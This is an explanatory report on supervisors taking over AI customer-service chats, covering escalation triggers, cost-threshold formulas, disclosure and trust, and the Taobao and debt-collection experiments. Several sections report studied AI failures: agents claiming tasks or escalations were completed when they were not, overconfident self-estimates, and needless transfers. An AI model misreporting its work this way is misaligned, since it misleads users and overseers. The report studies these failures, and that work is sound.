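# Human Takeover of Live AI Conversations: When to Step In, Whether to Tell the User, and the Effect on Trust

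## What a mid-conversation takeover is

Companies, clinics and public bodies now use AI agents to talk with the people they serve. An AI agent here is a program, built on a language model, that holds a conversation with a user (a customer, patient or caller) and can also act, for instance by issuing a refund. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for it. Some operators have supervisors, people who watch the conversations and can step in. A takeover happens when a supervisor starts answering the user in place of the AI, partway through a conversation.

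### A refund that came up short

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, and includes an example conversation in an appendix. The customer says hello, and the AI asks whether the question is about a closed transaction. The customer says no, and writes that they paid 653 but got only 598 back. The AI only apologizes. The customer then sends a screenshot of the refund bill. The AI follows its standard operating procedures, the same scripts that workers on the platform use, and replies that the refund has gone through and there is no issue with it.

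After three rounds, a worker takes over. The customer protests that they have not even opened the package, and the worker asks for a moment to check. The customer then asks, "Where is my money?" The worker has the customer confirm the order number and finds that the missing 55 was a service fee the customer had left out of the refund request. The worker refunds it, the money arrives a round later, and the chat ends with thanks and good wishes.

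The AI's last answer was probably true, since the refund the customer had asked for did go through, but it was useless to someone who was 55 short. The customer didn't lose their temper. Wang and colleagues had a language model score the customer's negative feeling in each round from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severe), and the score never rose above 2.

### Who calls, what passes, who knows, who finishes

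An escalation is the signal that a person should take over. The AI can raise it by giving up a case, the user can ask for a person, a supervisor can decide to step in, or a separate monitoring program can raise an alarm. Taobao ran two such monitors beside the AI, one to scan the customer's wording for frustration and the other to detect requests that had drifted beyond what the AI could handle. Its supervisors could also step in unprompted. Wang and colleagues attribute the refund escalation to the AI's failure to settle the discrepancy, but don't say who or what raised it. Where the AI or a monitor decides, the operator may set a threshold for the AI's estimated chance of being right, below which a person should take over. Research on automated cars similarly distinguishes takeovers that the car requests from those that the driver starts unasked, and *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour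 in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) notes that most studies cover only those the car requests.

A takeover can give the person more than the ability to reply, though the reply box is the only visible part. The Taobao worker solved the problem by paying out 55. A worker who could type but not pay could have explained the fee and apologised better than the AI had, but the customer would still have been short of the money. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), a review of driving research, distinguishes between authority (what the driver or the system may do), control (the power to influence what the vehicle does), ability and responsibility. It criticises most of the literature for looking at control authority and ignoring how the four relate.

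Responsibility does not always shift when control does. When a driver switches off the automation in a car that drives itself under limited conditions, the driver becomes fully responsible for the vehicle. On Taobao, a named worker was already responsible for completing the chat while the AI was writing the replies, so a takeover changed who wrote them much more than who was responsible for them. Workers there had about three chats open at once on average, and a supervisor in that position may well be responsible for replies they have not read.

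The person also needs to know what has happened so far. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) says that customer service products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce pass on the conversation history or a summary, but finds no evidence in these examples that the recipient has understood it. A warm transfer deals with this by keeping the first party in the conversation until the second has answered and heard the background.

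Takeovers differ in whether and when the operator tells the user. In the refund chat, no message marks the change. The AI and the worker both address the customer as "dear", and a reader who saw only the messages could not tell where the worker took over. Unless the screen showed something that the transcript omits, this was a silent takeover, one that the operator does not tell the user about. An operator can instead give up-front notice, telling the user at the start that a person may step in, or step-in notice, telling them when it happens.

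On Taobao, the worker who took over a chat also finished it. Other designs include a hand-back, which returns the conversation to the AI. If the worker had handed the chat back after paying the 55, the AI would have resumed a conversation containing promises it had not made.

### Practices that resemble a takeover

An interruption stops or pauses the AI, whether or not a person then takes over. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) found controls for both interruption and takeover among the 22 agent systems they analysed. They point out that an interruption raises the questions of whether the agent should abort at once or finish its current step, and how to undo what it has just done. These questions arise, for example, when someone interrupts an AI halfway through a refund.

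People who interrupt an AI often want it to continue in a different way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) categorized the reasons users interrupted its programming agent, Claude Code. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Only 7% of interruptions came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and another 7% from users who had enough help to continue alone. Programmers are supervising their own tool, though, and can leave it paused while they think. In a service chat, if nobody follows up after interrupting the AI, the user is left waiting for a reply.

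Approving or editing the AI's drafts is different again, because the person works on the AI's message before it reaches the user. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) give their own refund case in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft technical standard from the company Brightbeam AI. An AI agent drafts a reply and proposes a goodwill credit above a policy limit, which triggers a review. The reviewer rewrites the wording, changes the amount and records why. Because the new amount exceeds a higher limit, a second reviewer has to agree before another agent issues the credit. People made the important decisions, but no one took over a conversation. CHAP logs approval, override, pause, escalation and handoff as separate events. An operator that doesn't separate them in its records cannot work out how often a person replaced the AI.

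Standing by to interrupt an AI can partly replace reviewing each step. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, as users stopped checking every action and instead stepped in when something went wrong.

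"Takeover" can also mean a user taking control of their own software agent. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, when the agent is operating a web browser and a site needs a login, it pauses and prompts the user to take over the browser. The user types the password and returns control, and the agent tries to continue from where it stopped, which sometimes fails. How much control a user can take depends on the agent's design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes agents whose work the user can take over at any time, and more autonomous ones that the user may only be able to pause and redirect.

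Stopping and resuming work the same way in service chats as in these agents, but the social situation is different. With an agent, the user is the one who takes over, so they know who is in control. Takeover also affects privacy in opposite ways. OpenAI's agent captures no screenshots while the user controls the browser, so that part of the session is private. When a supervisor steps into a service chat, a human starts reading the user's messages, if one wasn't already.

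### Trust, reliance and satisfaction

Trust is the user's belief that the system will serve them well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the user's behavior in following the system's answers, delegating to it, and coming back to it. Satisfaction is how the user judges the conversation, typically with a score out of five at the end.

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), the source of much of this vocabulary, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances permit. Someone may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust scale did follow the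 AI's recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so trust scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following advice.

People can also rely heavily on something they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used the AI instead because it was private and always available. One student thought it was terrible at maths but used it anyway because it was the only option at two in the morning. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they give reason to doubt that heavy use indicates trust.

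Agreement also does not prove reliance in any deep sense. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a user who accepts the AI's advice may have reached the same answer alone. Chat logs are similarly limited. They record what users write next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes, show little of their private beliefs and later decisions.

Satisfaction can differ from both, and from whether the problem was solved. When the Taobao AI finished a chat alone, customers rated it 0.86 points lower than comparable chats with people, yet they were no more likely to return within seven days with the same problem. Customers rated only 17% of all chats in the experiment. A simple count of return visits can also mislead, because it combines customers who return with a new question, which shows reliance on the service, and customers who return with the old question,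 which shows that the service failed.

The transcript of the refund chat reveals little about the customer and nothing about trust. The thanks at the end look like satisfaction. The customer's persistence after two unhelpful replies might look like reliance, but a person who is owed 55 has few other options.

### Calibrated trust

The useful standard for trust is calibration, which is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of distrust is paper mills where some workers rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit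 the controllers could have provided.

The ship's crew resemble supervisors more than users. Their job was to watch the automation, and they could step in, but they trusted it too much to do so. Calibrating trust therefore matters for both the supervisor and the user in a monitored conversation. It also applies to each function separately, which Lee and See discuss as the specificity of trust. A Taobao customer could sensibly trust the AI to report the status of a refund but not to work out why the amount was wrong.

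A silent takeover can mislead users about how much to trust the AI. If the customer believed that the same assistant had handled all nine rounds, the good outcome would tend to raise their trust in the AI, even though its own three replies had not helped.

### What customer service, crisis lines and driving can show

Customer service provides the most direct evidence, because an AI talks with the public, a person takes over from it, and companies can run large randomised experiments. However, the stakes are low, and the Taobao AI, developed in May 2024 and now several model generations old, handled only standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of chat volume. Crisis lines deal with people who may be in immediate danger, so their practice is relevant to keeping someone in the conversation during a handover and to the harm a delay can do. But one person typically hands over to another,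 so this practice doesn't show how a caller would react on learning that an AI had been answering. Researchers also cannot ethically withhold help at random to measure its effect. Research on automated driving offers precise timings. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and reports that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to resume control, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. It also finds that too little warning leads to poor takeovers and that unnecessarily long warning makes them worse again, partly because drivers can take an early request for a false alarm. These times do not apply to conversations, because a driver is both the user and the person taking over, and is already behind the wheel, whereas a supervisor has to read the conversation before saying anything useful. Laboratory times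 do not even apply cleanly to the road, where the average across 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers was 1.14 seconds.

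## Setting the rule for when to take over

A takeover uses a supervisor's time and often makes the user wait, so it is worthwhile only when the AI's likely mistakes would do more harm. The decision depends on how much time and waiting the takeover would involve, how harmful an error would be, and how likely the AI is to be right.

### The cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn this comparison into a formula. Suppose a takeover costs c_l, chiefly the person's labour, and an error that nobody corrects costs c_w, which is larger. If the AI has a chance p of being right, letting it carry on costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. A takeover costs c_l every time, assuming for now that the person never errs. The AI should therefore give way when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

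p < 1 − c_l/c_w

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a takeover costs 4 and an error costs 40, the threshold is 0.90. When the AI has an 87% chance of being right, letting it continue costs 0.13 × 40 = 5.2 on average, so a takeover at 4 is cheaper. At 92%, the average cost falls to 3.2 and the AI should continue. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so an operator that can't price either in money can ask how many takeovers it would accept to prevent one error. An answer of ten also gives a threshold of 0.90.

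People make mistakes too. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule that allows for them. Shaikh's case is a small language model handing a problem to a larger one, but the algebra is the same when a person takes over. If the person is right with probability q, a takeover costs c_l plus (1 − q) × c_w, and the threshold becomes

q − c_l/c_w

when further AI steps cost nothing. With a person who is right 95% of the time, the threshold in the example drops from 0.90 to 0.85. The AI with an 87% chance should now keep the conversation, because its expected cost of 5.2 is less than the 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 6 for a takeover.

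This threshold stays below q however costly the error, because c_l/c_w is always more than zero. If q is 0.95 and a takeover costs 4, the threshold is 0.94 for an error cost of 400 and 0.949 for an error cost of 4,000. By this rule, an AI that is right 96% of the time should keep even the most dangerous conversation, because the person would be wrong more often. Many operators would balk at that, and the formula's assumption that an error costs the same whoever makes it is open to doubt. If regulators or the public would punish an AI's mistake more harshly than a person's, the threshold can rise above q.

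The value of q also has to reflect the person's success rate on the conversations the AI hands over, which may be harder than average. Shaikh's simulation kept q at 0.90 regardless of difficulty, and Shaikh warns that this overstates how well the two models perform together. If workers solve only 80% of the cases passed to them, the threshold in the example falls to 0.70.

Shaikh's full formula adds a term for the cost of letting the AI finish. If n steps remain and each costs k, the threshold rises by n × k/c_w. Computing a chat reply costs little, but an operator may want to include the user's time in k. The threshold can then exceed q, but only if the remaining steps would cost more than the takeover.

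All these formulas compare taking over now with letting the AI finish. They leave out the option of letting the AI take one more step and then deciding with better information. Shaikh tested that option by simulating 40,000 problems. A system that applied the simple threshold at every step handed over 62% of problems at the first step and got 93.4% of answers right. A system that also accounted for the value of waiting handed over 40% in all, spent less and got 96.0% right. In the simulation, though, nobody saw the small model's work until it was finished, so waiting harmed no one. A chat user reads each reply as it arrives, so waiting does almost no harm while the AI is asking for an order number but can do much more when its next message may be a wrong answer.

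### The thresholds that models apply unprompted

An AI that gets no rule from its operator about when to escalate still follows an implicit one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from four families on records of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. The model first made a prediction, then chose between acting on it and escalating. Each case included a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind. The researchers compared cases with different stated accuracies to find the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

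The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, whose fitted lines stayed above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy. If the person who takes over never errs, a threshold of 53% corresponds to treating an error as about twice as bad as a takeover. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, had a threshold of 91%, which corresponds to treating an error as eleven times as bad. Neither model had received any information about how bad an error or a takeover would be. An operator that swaps one model for another can therefore change its takeover policy without meaning to.

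The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to calculate the accuracy its behaviour implied. This implied accuracy was too high in 201 of 304 model-condition pairs (66%). GPT-5-mini's averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the gaps ranged from 38 points too low on some loan cases to 27 points too high on some toxic comments. Overconfidence lowers the effective threshold by the same amount, so a 10-point overestimate turns a threshold of 0.90 into 0.80.

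Prompting helped most when it both told the model how bad an error is compared with a takeover and let it reason. The table gives the share of correct choices when an error is four times as bad as a takeover, which puts the threshold at 75%.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy figure and cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
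| Accuracy figure and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| All three | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, did better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation: read the accuracy figure, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film ratings, which the training had left out. Without the accuracy figure, it chose correctly about 84% of the time. Its arithmetic was still right, but it made up an accuracy, typically 75% to 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the correct choice often depends on that figure, only 48% to 68% of its choices were correct. The model had learned to apply the rule, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right.

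### Choosing a trigger

A live chat doesn't come with a sentence stating the AI's accuracy, so operators rely on indirect signals that a takeover may be due.

**The AI's own confidence** is the easiest signal to collect. It can catch requests that the model identifies as unclear, but it misses cases where the model is wrong but reports high confidence. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, ran five small open models through invented healthcare episodes in which the model had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. Stated confidence averaged between 0.83 and 0.95 and was nearly the same for right and wrong decisions. A rule that used confidence alone changed none of the models' choices. Even when told that a missed escalation was worse than a needless one, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the escalations the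 benchmark required. One model asked a clarifying question in 70% of the cases it should have escalated, which would have looked diligent to a supervisor.

An AI can also fail while appearing to succeed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined recorded tests of AI customer service agents for cases where the agent says a job is done but the database shows it isn't. These made up 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks. The operator learns of them only when the user returns to ask about, say, a missing refund. Other AI models did little better than chance at spotting them because they treated confident closing words as proof. A simple classifier that counts words found 72% of them by flagging a tenth of conversations, and half of its flags were false alarms.

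**Repeated failure**, such as a third clarifying question on the same point, can trigger a takeover without relying on the AI's judgement of itself. It catches conversations that are going in circles, but only late. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three AI models rate each turn of failed support chats. Only 4.7% of turns pointed clearly to the failure, and the first of these came on average 73% of the way through. Their monitor learns from the outcomes of past chats and has a setting that trades early alerts against accurate ones. The agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) keeps running counts of clarifications and of requests for a person, and resets them when the subject changes so that earlier problems don't carry over. But a user whom the AI fails once on each of four subjects may then never reach the limit. A limit set too high shows up in the logs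 as long chats with a takeover near the end.

**A change of topic** matters because an estimate of the AI's accuracy holds only for the kind of case it came from. Advani's classifier did much worse when it was trained on airline chats and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Zheng and colleagues tuned an escalation rule on three kinds of healthcare task, and on a fourth it missed up to half of the required escalations. A topic trigger therefore catches requests for which the operator has no track record, but it misses a new problem within a familiar topic. The Taobao customer's question stayed on a refund throughout, and the AI still couldn't account for the missing 55. A trigger that fires too rarely leaves users with fluent standard answers to questions they didn't ask, while one that fires too easily transfers them over a passing remark.

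**Signs of anger** usually appear after the AI has already failed the user. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, examined 555 real conversations with a system that books appointments and routes callers. The company's keyword filter for insults and swearing raised no false alarms, but it detected only 1% of frustrated users. Most showed frustration by repeating themselves in very short messages. GPT-4o, given whole conversations, detected 96%, but about a quarter of its alarms were false. Every method made errors on long negotiations, in which a user calmly turns down one time slot after another.

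On phone calls, some of the evidence for a takeover is in the caller's tone. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) describes a patient who says "No." calmly, then says it again in frustration eighteen turns later. The transcript doesn't distinguish the two. Models that process speech directly only partly solve this. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), seven of eight models detected strong acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in a synthetic voice unless the words expressed it too. Frustration may be easier to detect in real voices, since two leading models in *Does the Voice Matter?* missed another patient's frustration in the transcript but identified it from the audio.

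A rule that triggers a takeover when the user gets angry misses calm users who were given wrong answers, like the Taobao customer, and those users leave without complaining. It also tends to act late, and Wang and colleagues found that takeovers prompted by frustration were much less effective at restoring service quality.

**A request for a person** is the trigger that needs the least interpretation. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found such requests frequent and explicit in real use but almost absent from a laboratory dataset, so an agent developed only on laboratory data may handle them badly. The trigger misses users who don't know they can ask, and it can also fire when the AI has done nothing wrong. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated airline passenger who wants compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent correctly refuses, the passenger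 asks whether it is calling them a liar and demands a supervisor, and the agent transfers them. Wu and colleagues call the transfer unhelpful, but it might settle the matter if the supervisor can offer a goodwill payment, though not if they can only repeat the policy. If staff merely repeat the AI's refusal in chat after chat, this trigger is wasting their time. Where the law gives users a right to a person, the operator has to transfer them whether or not it helps.

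**An irreversible action**, such as closing an account, raises the error cost c_w because nobody can undo a mistake, though p, the chance that the AI is right, may be unchanged. If a takeover costs 4 and the person makes no mistakes, raising the error cost from 40 to 400 lifts the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99. Software can detect this trigger reliably, because the AI has to call a tool to act, and the operator can hold the call until a person steps in. The trigger misses harm done by words alone. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a full refund that the contract doesn't allow, and one wrong reply is to promise it. The trigger also misses Advani's false successes, where the AI reports an action that never happened. These failures show up as promises that the operator must honour or break. If the list of protected actions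 is too long, supervisors face a queue of routine approvals.

### Agents that transfer too often and too seldom

Newer models usually reach the right decision, but with some kinds of customer they are more likely to end the conversation wrongly. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on 132 customer service tasks, each with a policy that specified when to escalate. A language model played the customer, either neutrally or with a particular trait. Twelve of the 14 models in the main analysis made the decision the policy required in more than 90% of conversations. The share of conversations that failed solely because of how they ended was 1.3% with neutral customers, 9.0% with customers who wanted reasons, and 7.7% with customers who gave up early.

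Agents made needless transfers most often when customers wanted reasons. In 41 of the tasks, the agent was supposed to approve the request, carry it out and close the case. When the customer then asked why the problem had occurred, most agents replied that they couldn't see a cause and offered a manager. Conversations with these customers ended in a transfer to a manager 31.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for neutral customers, and the benchmark graded 152 of the 179 transfers as wrong. In one task that Deng and colleagues followed across 20 models, 17 transferred the customer, and an AI judge that never saw the policy also scored those conversations lower for meeting the customer's needs, though a real customer might welcome a manager's call.

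The agent missed escalations because customers gave up early. In 34 tasks, it had to refuse the request, take a callback number and notify a manager. Customers who said "never mind" at the refusal left before the agent had finished the other two steps, and the completion rate fell from 71.6% to 47.7%.

The same models make both errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 92.7% of tasks with neutral customers and 12.4 points fewer with each of these two kinds of customer. Moving its threshold would reduce one error and increase the other. More specific instructions might reduce both. The model could be told to close an approved case after explaining that the record gives no cause, and to take the callback number before announcing a refusal.

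To count such errors in its own chats, an operator needs to define them carefully. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) describes agents that traced a phone fault to a locked SIM card, could not unlock it and correctly transferred the user. AI judges with identical instructions sometimes marked these transfers as successes and sometimes as failures. *SCOPE* (2026) uses two questions: whether the conversation warranted an escalation, and whether the agent's last reply made one. Opening a ticket for a human specialist counts as an escalation, but giving the user a phone number does not. A slightly early transfer need not count as a full error, according to *Time to Transfer* (2020), an early paper on predicting when a chatbot should hand over to a human.

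A reply that says a case was escalated still doesn't prove that anyone received it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* includes a task in which the system blocks every step of an escalation, and the agent fails if it reports that it escalated the ticket. Operators need to check the supervisors' queue as well as the transcript.

### When a fixed rule should replace the calculation

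For some conversations, nobody can estimate the AI's accuracy well enough to use the formula. When an error would be very serious, the threshold lies just below q, so the choice depends on whether the AI or the person is right slightly more often. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, the models' estimates of their own accuracy were off by far more than that, and Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its accuracy by as much as 41 points. Shaikh argues that improving the estimate matters more than refining the rule, and the simulation illustrates why. When 30% of the failing cases gave the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system handed over 37% of problems instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

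An operator who can't reliably estimate the AI's chance of being right should assign the whole class of cases to people, if people handle that class better. This applies to irreversible actions and to dangers so rare that the operator has few past examples, although rules for rare dangers produce many false alarms. It also applies where the user is entitled to deal with a person, since that entitlement doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is.

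Fixed rules work best when they refer to something the system records, such as the amount of money, the type of action or the number of failed attempts. Rules that depend on wording break easily. Zheng and colleagues wrote detectors for contradictions, missing information and danger signs, and five models using them missed only 12% to 24% of required escalations. But when the researchers reworded 30 trigger phrases, each detector went from finding all of its phrases to finding none. The detectors also raised false alarms at "no blisters", and one reported a numb arm because "pharmacy, lot number" contains the letters "arm" and "numb".

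Language models handle varied wording better, so some operators use one to interpret the conversation and a fixed rule to decide what happens next. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, the model can propose a handoff, but fixed rules applied to the recorded state decide whether it happens. Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Customers in Distress*, describe a similar arrangement at the bank NatWest. A separate model checks for customers who want to stop or who show signs of vulnerability, and directs them to a more suitable channel, such as a specialist phone line. In tests with prepared trigger phrases, more than 90% of its alarms were correct and it caught more than 90% of the cases. Distressed customers may be harder to recognise than prepared phrases, and in the same project an AI judge's ratings of frustration agreed with human experts' ratings only about 60% of the time.

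An operator that sends every case of one kind to a person assumes that the AI falls below the threshold on all of them, so someone still has to weigh the harm of missed escalations against that of needless ones. Zheng and colleagues decided before their test that a missed escalation was five times as bad as a needless one, then repeated the analysis at ten times. Neither figure measured actual harm, but their detectors beat prompting alone at both, so the result depends less on a guess. An operator can also test its own rules under different weights. If its records later show that the AI exceeds the threshold on a class of cases reserved for people, the rule is doing more harm than good.

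## Taking over early or late in customer service

The cost rule treats the chance that the person taking over will be right as fixed, whether they join in the second round of a conversation or the tenth. If that chance falls as a conversation goes wrong, an operator that waits for firmer evidence of failure may take over too late to help. The Taobao experiment provides the most evidence on this, although it shows which takeovers went well more clearly than why they did.

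### Results by type of escalation

Wang and colleagues studied 647 service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024, and published their results in May 2026. For the first two weeks, people handled every chat. On 15 August, Alibaba switched on the AI for 302 randomly chosen workers, while the other 345 continued without it. Workers with the AI supervised it on standardised requests and answered all other customers themselves.

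On the standardised requests, chats in the AI group were about 15% shorter than in the comparison group, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower out of five. The share of customers who came back within seven days with the same problem rose by 2.3 percentage points. That rise was not statistically significant in the daily analysis, but a similar rise of 2.5 points in the hourly analysis was.

These averages mix chats that a person took over with chats that the AI finished. To separate them, Wang and colleagues paired each of 11,069 AI chats with a similar one that a worker in the comparison group had handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on factors including the type of problem, the customer's mood and urgency in the first message, and the worker's past performance. The table shows how each group of AI chats differed from its human-handled matches. Asterisks mark differences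 that are not statistically significant at the 5% level, and the last column gives the number of rated chats, including both the AI chats and their matches.

| What led to the takeover | AI chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating | Rated chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alarm | 4,879 (44.1%) | +21% | +0.4 points* | −0.01* | 1,667 |
| Emotional alarm | 954 (8.6%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 | 446 |
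| Supervisor's own decision | 1,362 (12.3%) | +10% | −3.2 points* | −0.52 | 418 |
| No takeover | 3,874 (35.0%) | −48% | −0.6 points* | −0.86 | 1,208 |

The durations differ from the published ones because Wang and colleagues read the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages. A coefficient of −0.646 multiplies duration by e^−0.646, or 0.52, so the chats the AI finished alone were 48% shorter, not 64.6%.

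When a person took over after a technical alarm, which meant that the request was beyond what the AI could handle, customers were as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout, and no more likely to come back. The chat took a fifth longer, so the AI's attempt mainly delayed them. After an emotional alarm, all three measures were worse, and ratings were about as low as when the AI finished alone. Results for chats that supervisors took over on their own initiative fell in between. These chats ran slightly long and were rated half a point lower, but may have left fewer problems unsolved.

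Chats that nobody took over account for about two thirds of the lost satisfaction, and the emotional alarms for less than a fifth, if each group's rating loss is multiplied by its share of the chats. Operators therefore have some reason to step in more often if they want higher ratings, but less if they mainly want problems solved, because customers whom the AI served alone didn't come back more often.

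The AI also affected chats about non-standard requests, which the supervising workers answered themselves. Customers rated the workers 0.09 points higher in these chats than they rated the comparison group, and the chats were just under 2% shorter. The workers switched away from these chats less often, which suggests that the AI had freed some of their attention. Since non-standard requests made up 94% of all chats, this small gain offset the large loss on the AI's chats, and the overall change in ratings was not statistically significant.

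### What workers did after taking over

Workers put less effort into chats they took over after an emotional alarm. They sent 8.9 messages on average after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical alarm and 9.9 when they stepped in unprompted. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to score what the workers wrote. It classified workers as proactive, for instance because they explained or followed up without being asked, in 44% of chats after an emotional alarm and about 57% in the other two groups. Workers also sought less information and offered weaker solutions after an emotional alarm, though they showed about as much empathy. When two research assistants scored 500 chats for each measure, their scores matched the model's more than 90% of the time.

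Wang and colleagues suggest that this is learned helplessness, in which workers stop trying because they think a chat is beyond repair. The pay scheme may have encouraged this. Alibaba multiplied workers' pay by a quality bonus on non-standard requests, but paid by volume for the type of chat the AI handled, so workers earned no more for a patient repair than for a quick finish. The same was true after a technical alarm, but it would matter most when a repair looked slow and unlikely to succeed.

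The drop in effort is fairly small, and one of the measures overstates it. Workers contributed 43% of the rounds in chats with an emotional alarm, compared with 65% after a technical one, but anyone who joins late will have a smaller share of the conversation. The number of rounds they contributed was nearly the same (5.1 and 5.5). Workers may also have sent fewer messages because the customer had already supplied the details or had stopped cooperating, so their low effort could be a result of a bad conversation as well as a cause of its bad ending.

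### Did the timing make the difference?

Wang and colleagues argue that the emotional takeovers did badly because they came late. By the time of an emotional takeover, customers were more upset and the AI had been answering for about seven rounds, compared with three or four before the other kinds. These round counts are rough estimates based on dividing the average number of human rounds by the average human share.

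However, Alibaba randomised which workers had the AI, not when or why a person took over. The emotional monitor selects chats that have already gone badly, but the researchers matched chats on how they began. Customers in the emotional group started out slightly calmer than those in the technical group (1.73 versus 1.84 on the five-point scale of negative feeling), so their openings gave little sign of what followed. Many of the comparison chats matched to them probably never went badly. A fairer comparison would use chats handled by human workers in which customers became equally upset, since those might also have run long and ended in poor ratings.

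The supervisors' own takeovers have a similar problem, because supervisors had about three chats open at once and could act only on trouble they noticed. They may also have chosen cases they knew how to fix. Alibaba didn't record whether the trouble was technical or emotional, so researchers can't use its records to compare early and late takeovers of chats with frustrated customers.

Timing alone doesn't explain the ratings either. Technical takeovers and supervisors' own takeovers both came early, and workers put in similar effort after each, yet ratings fell by half a point only after the supervisors' own. Ratings fell less after supervisors' own takeovers than after emotional alarms, but the 0.40-point difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The differences between these two groups in duration and repeat contact are much too large to be chance.

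Ratings are also selective. Customers rated 17% of chats overall, but 23% in the emotional comparison and 15% to 17% in the others. If customers who were angry with the AI were especially likely to leave a rating, the average would make that group look worse than it was.

Wang and colleagues don't report what Taobao told customers about the AI or the takeovers. This matters because the emotional monitor also detected customers who doubted the identity or competence of whoever was answering them. Some may have been annoyed because they suspected they were talking to a machine, and if a person took over without telling them, they would have kept suspecting it.

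An operator could test the effect of timing by bringing in a person immediately in a random half of the chats that set off the monitor's alarm, and two rounds later in the other half. Both halves would contain equally troubled conversations, so any difference in results would come from the delay.

### When people replace an AI caller after four days

A Chinese online lender ran a randomised experiment much like this, except that its human callers took over between phone calls rather than during one. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied borrowers who had fallen behind on payments for the second time. The lender set aside a random tenth of these cases, excluding very small debts. Human callers handled half of the selected cases from the second day after the due date. In the other half, an AI with a recognisably synthetic voice made the calls until the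 fifth day, and human callers took over on the sixth.

The researchers measured repayments as a share of the overdue amount, counting later payments slightly less. The cases that started with the AI were 9 percentage points behind after the first day of calls and 12 points behind by the fifth. Once people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30. It barely changed after that, and was 0.7 points a year later. The human callers recovered more than nine tenths of the AI's shortfall, most of it within five days.

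Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Among those who had dealt only with people, 60% missed the next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for those who had started with the AI, and the difference was still 1.3 points eleven months later.

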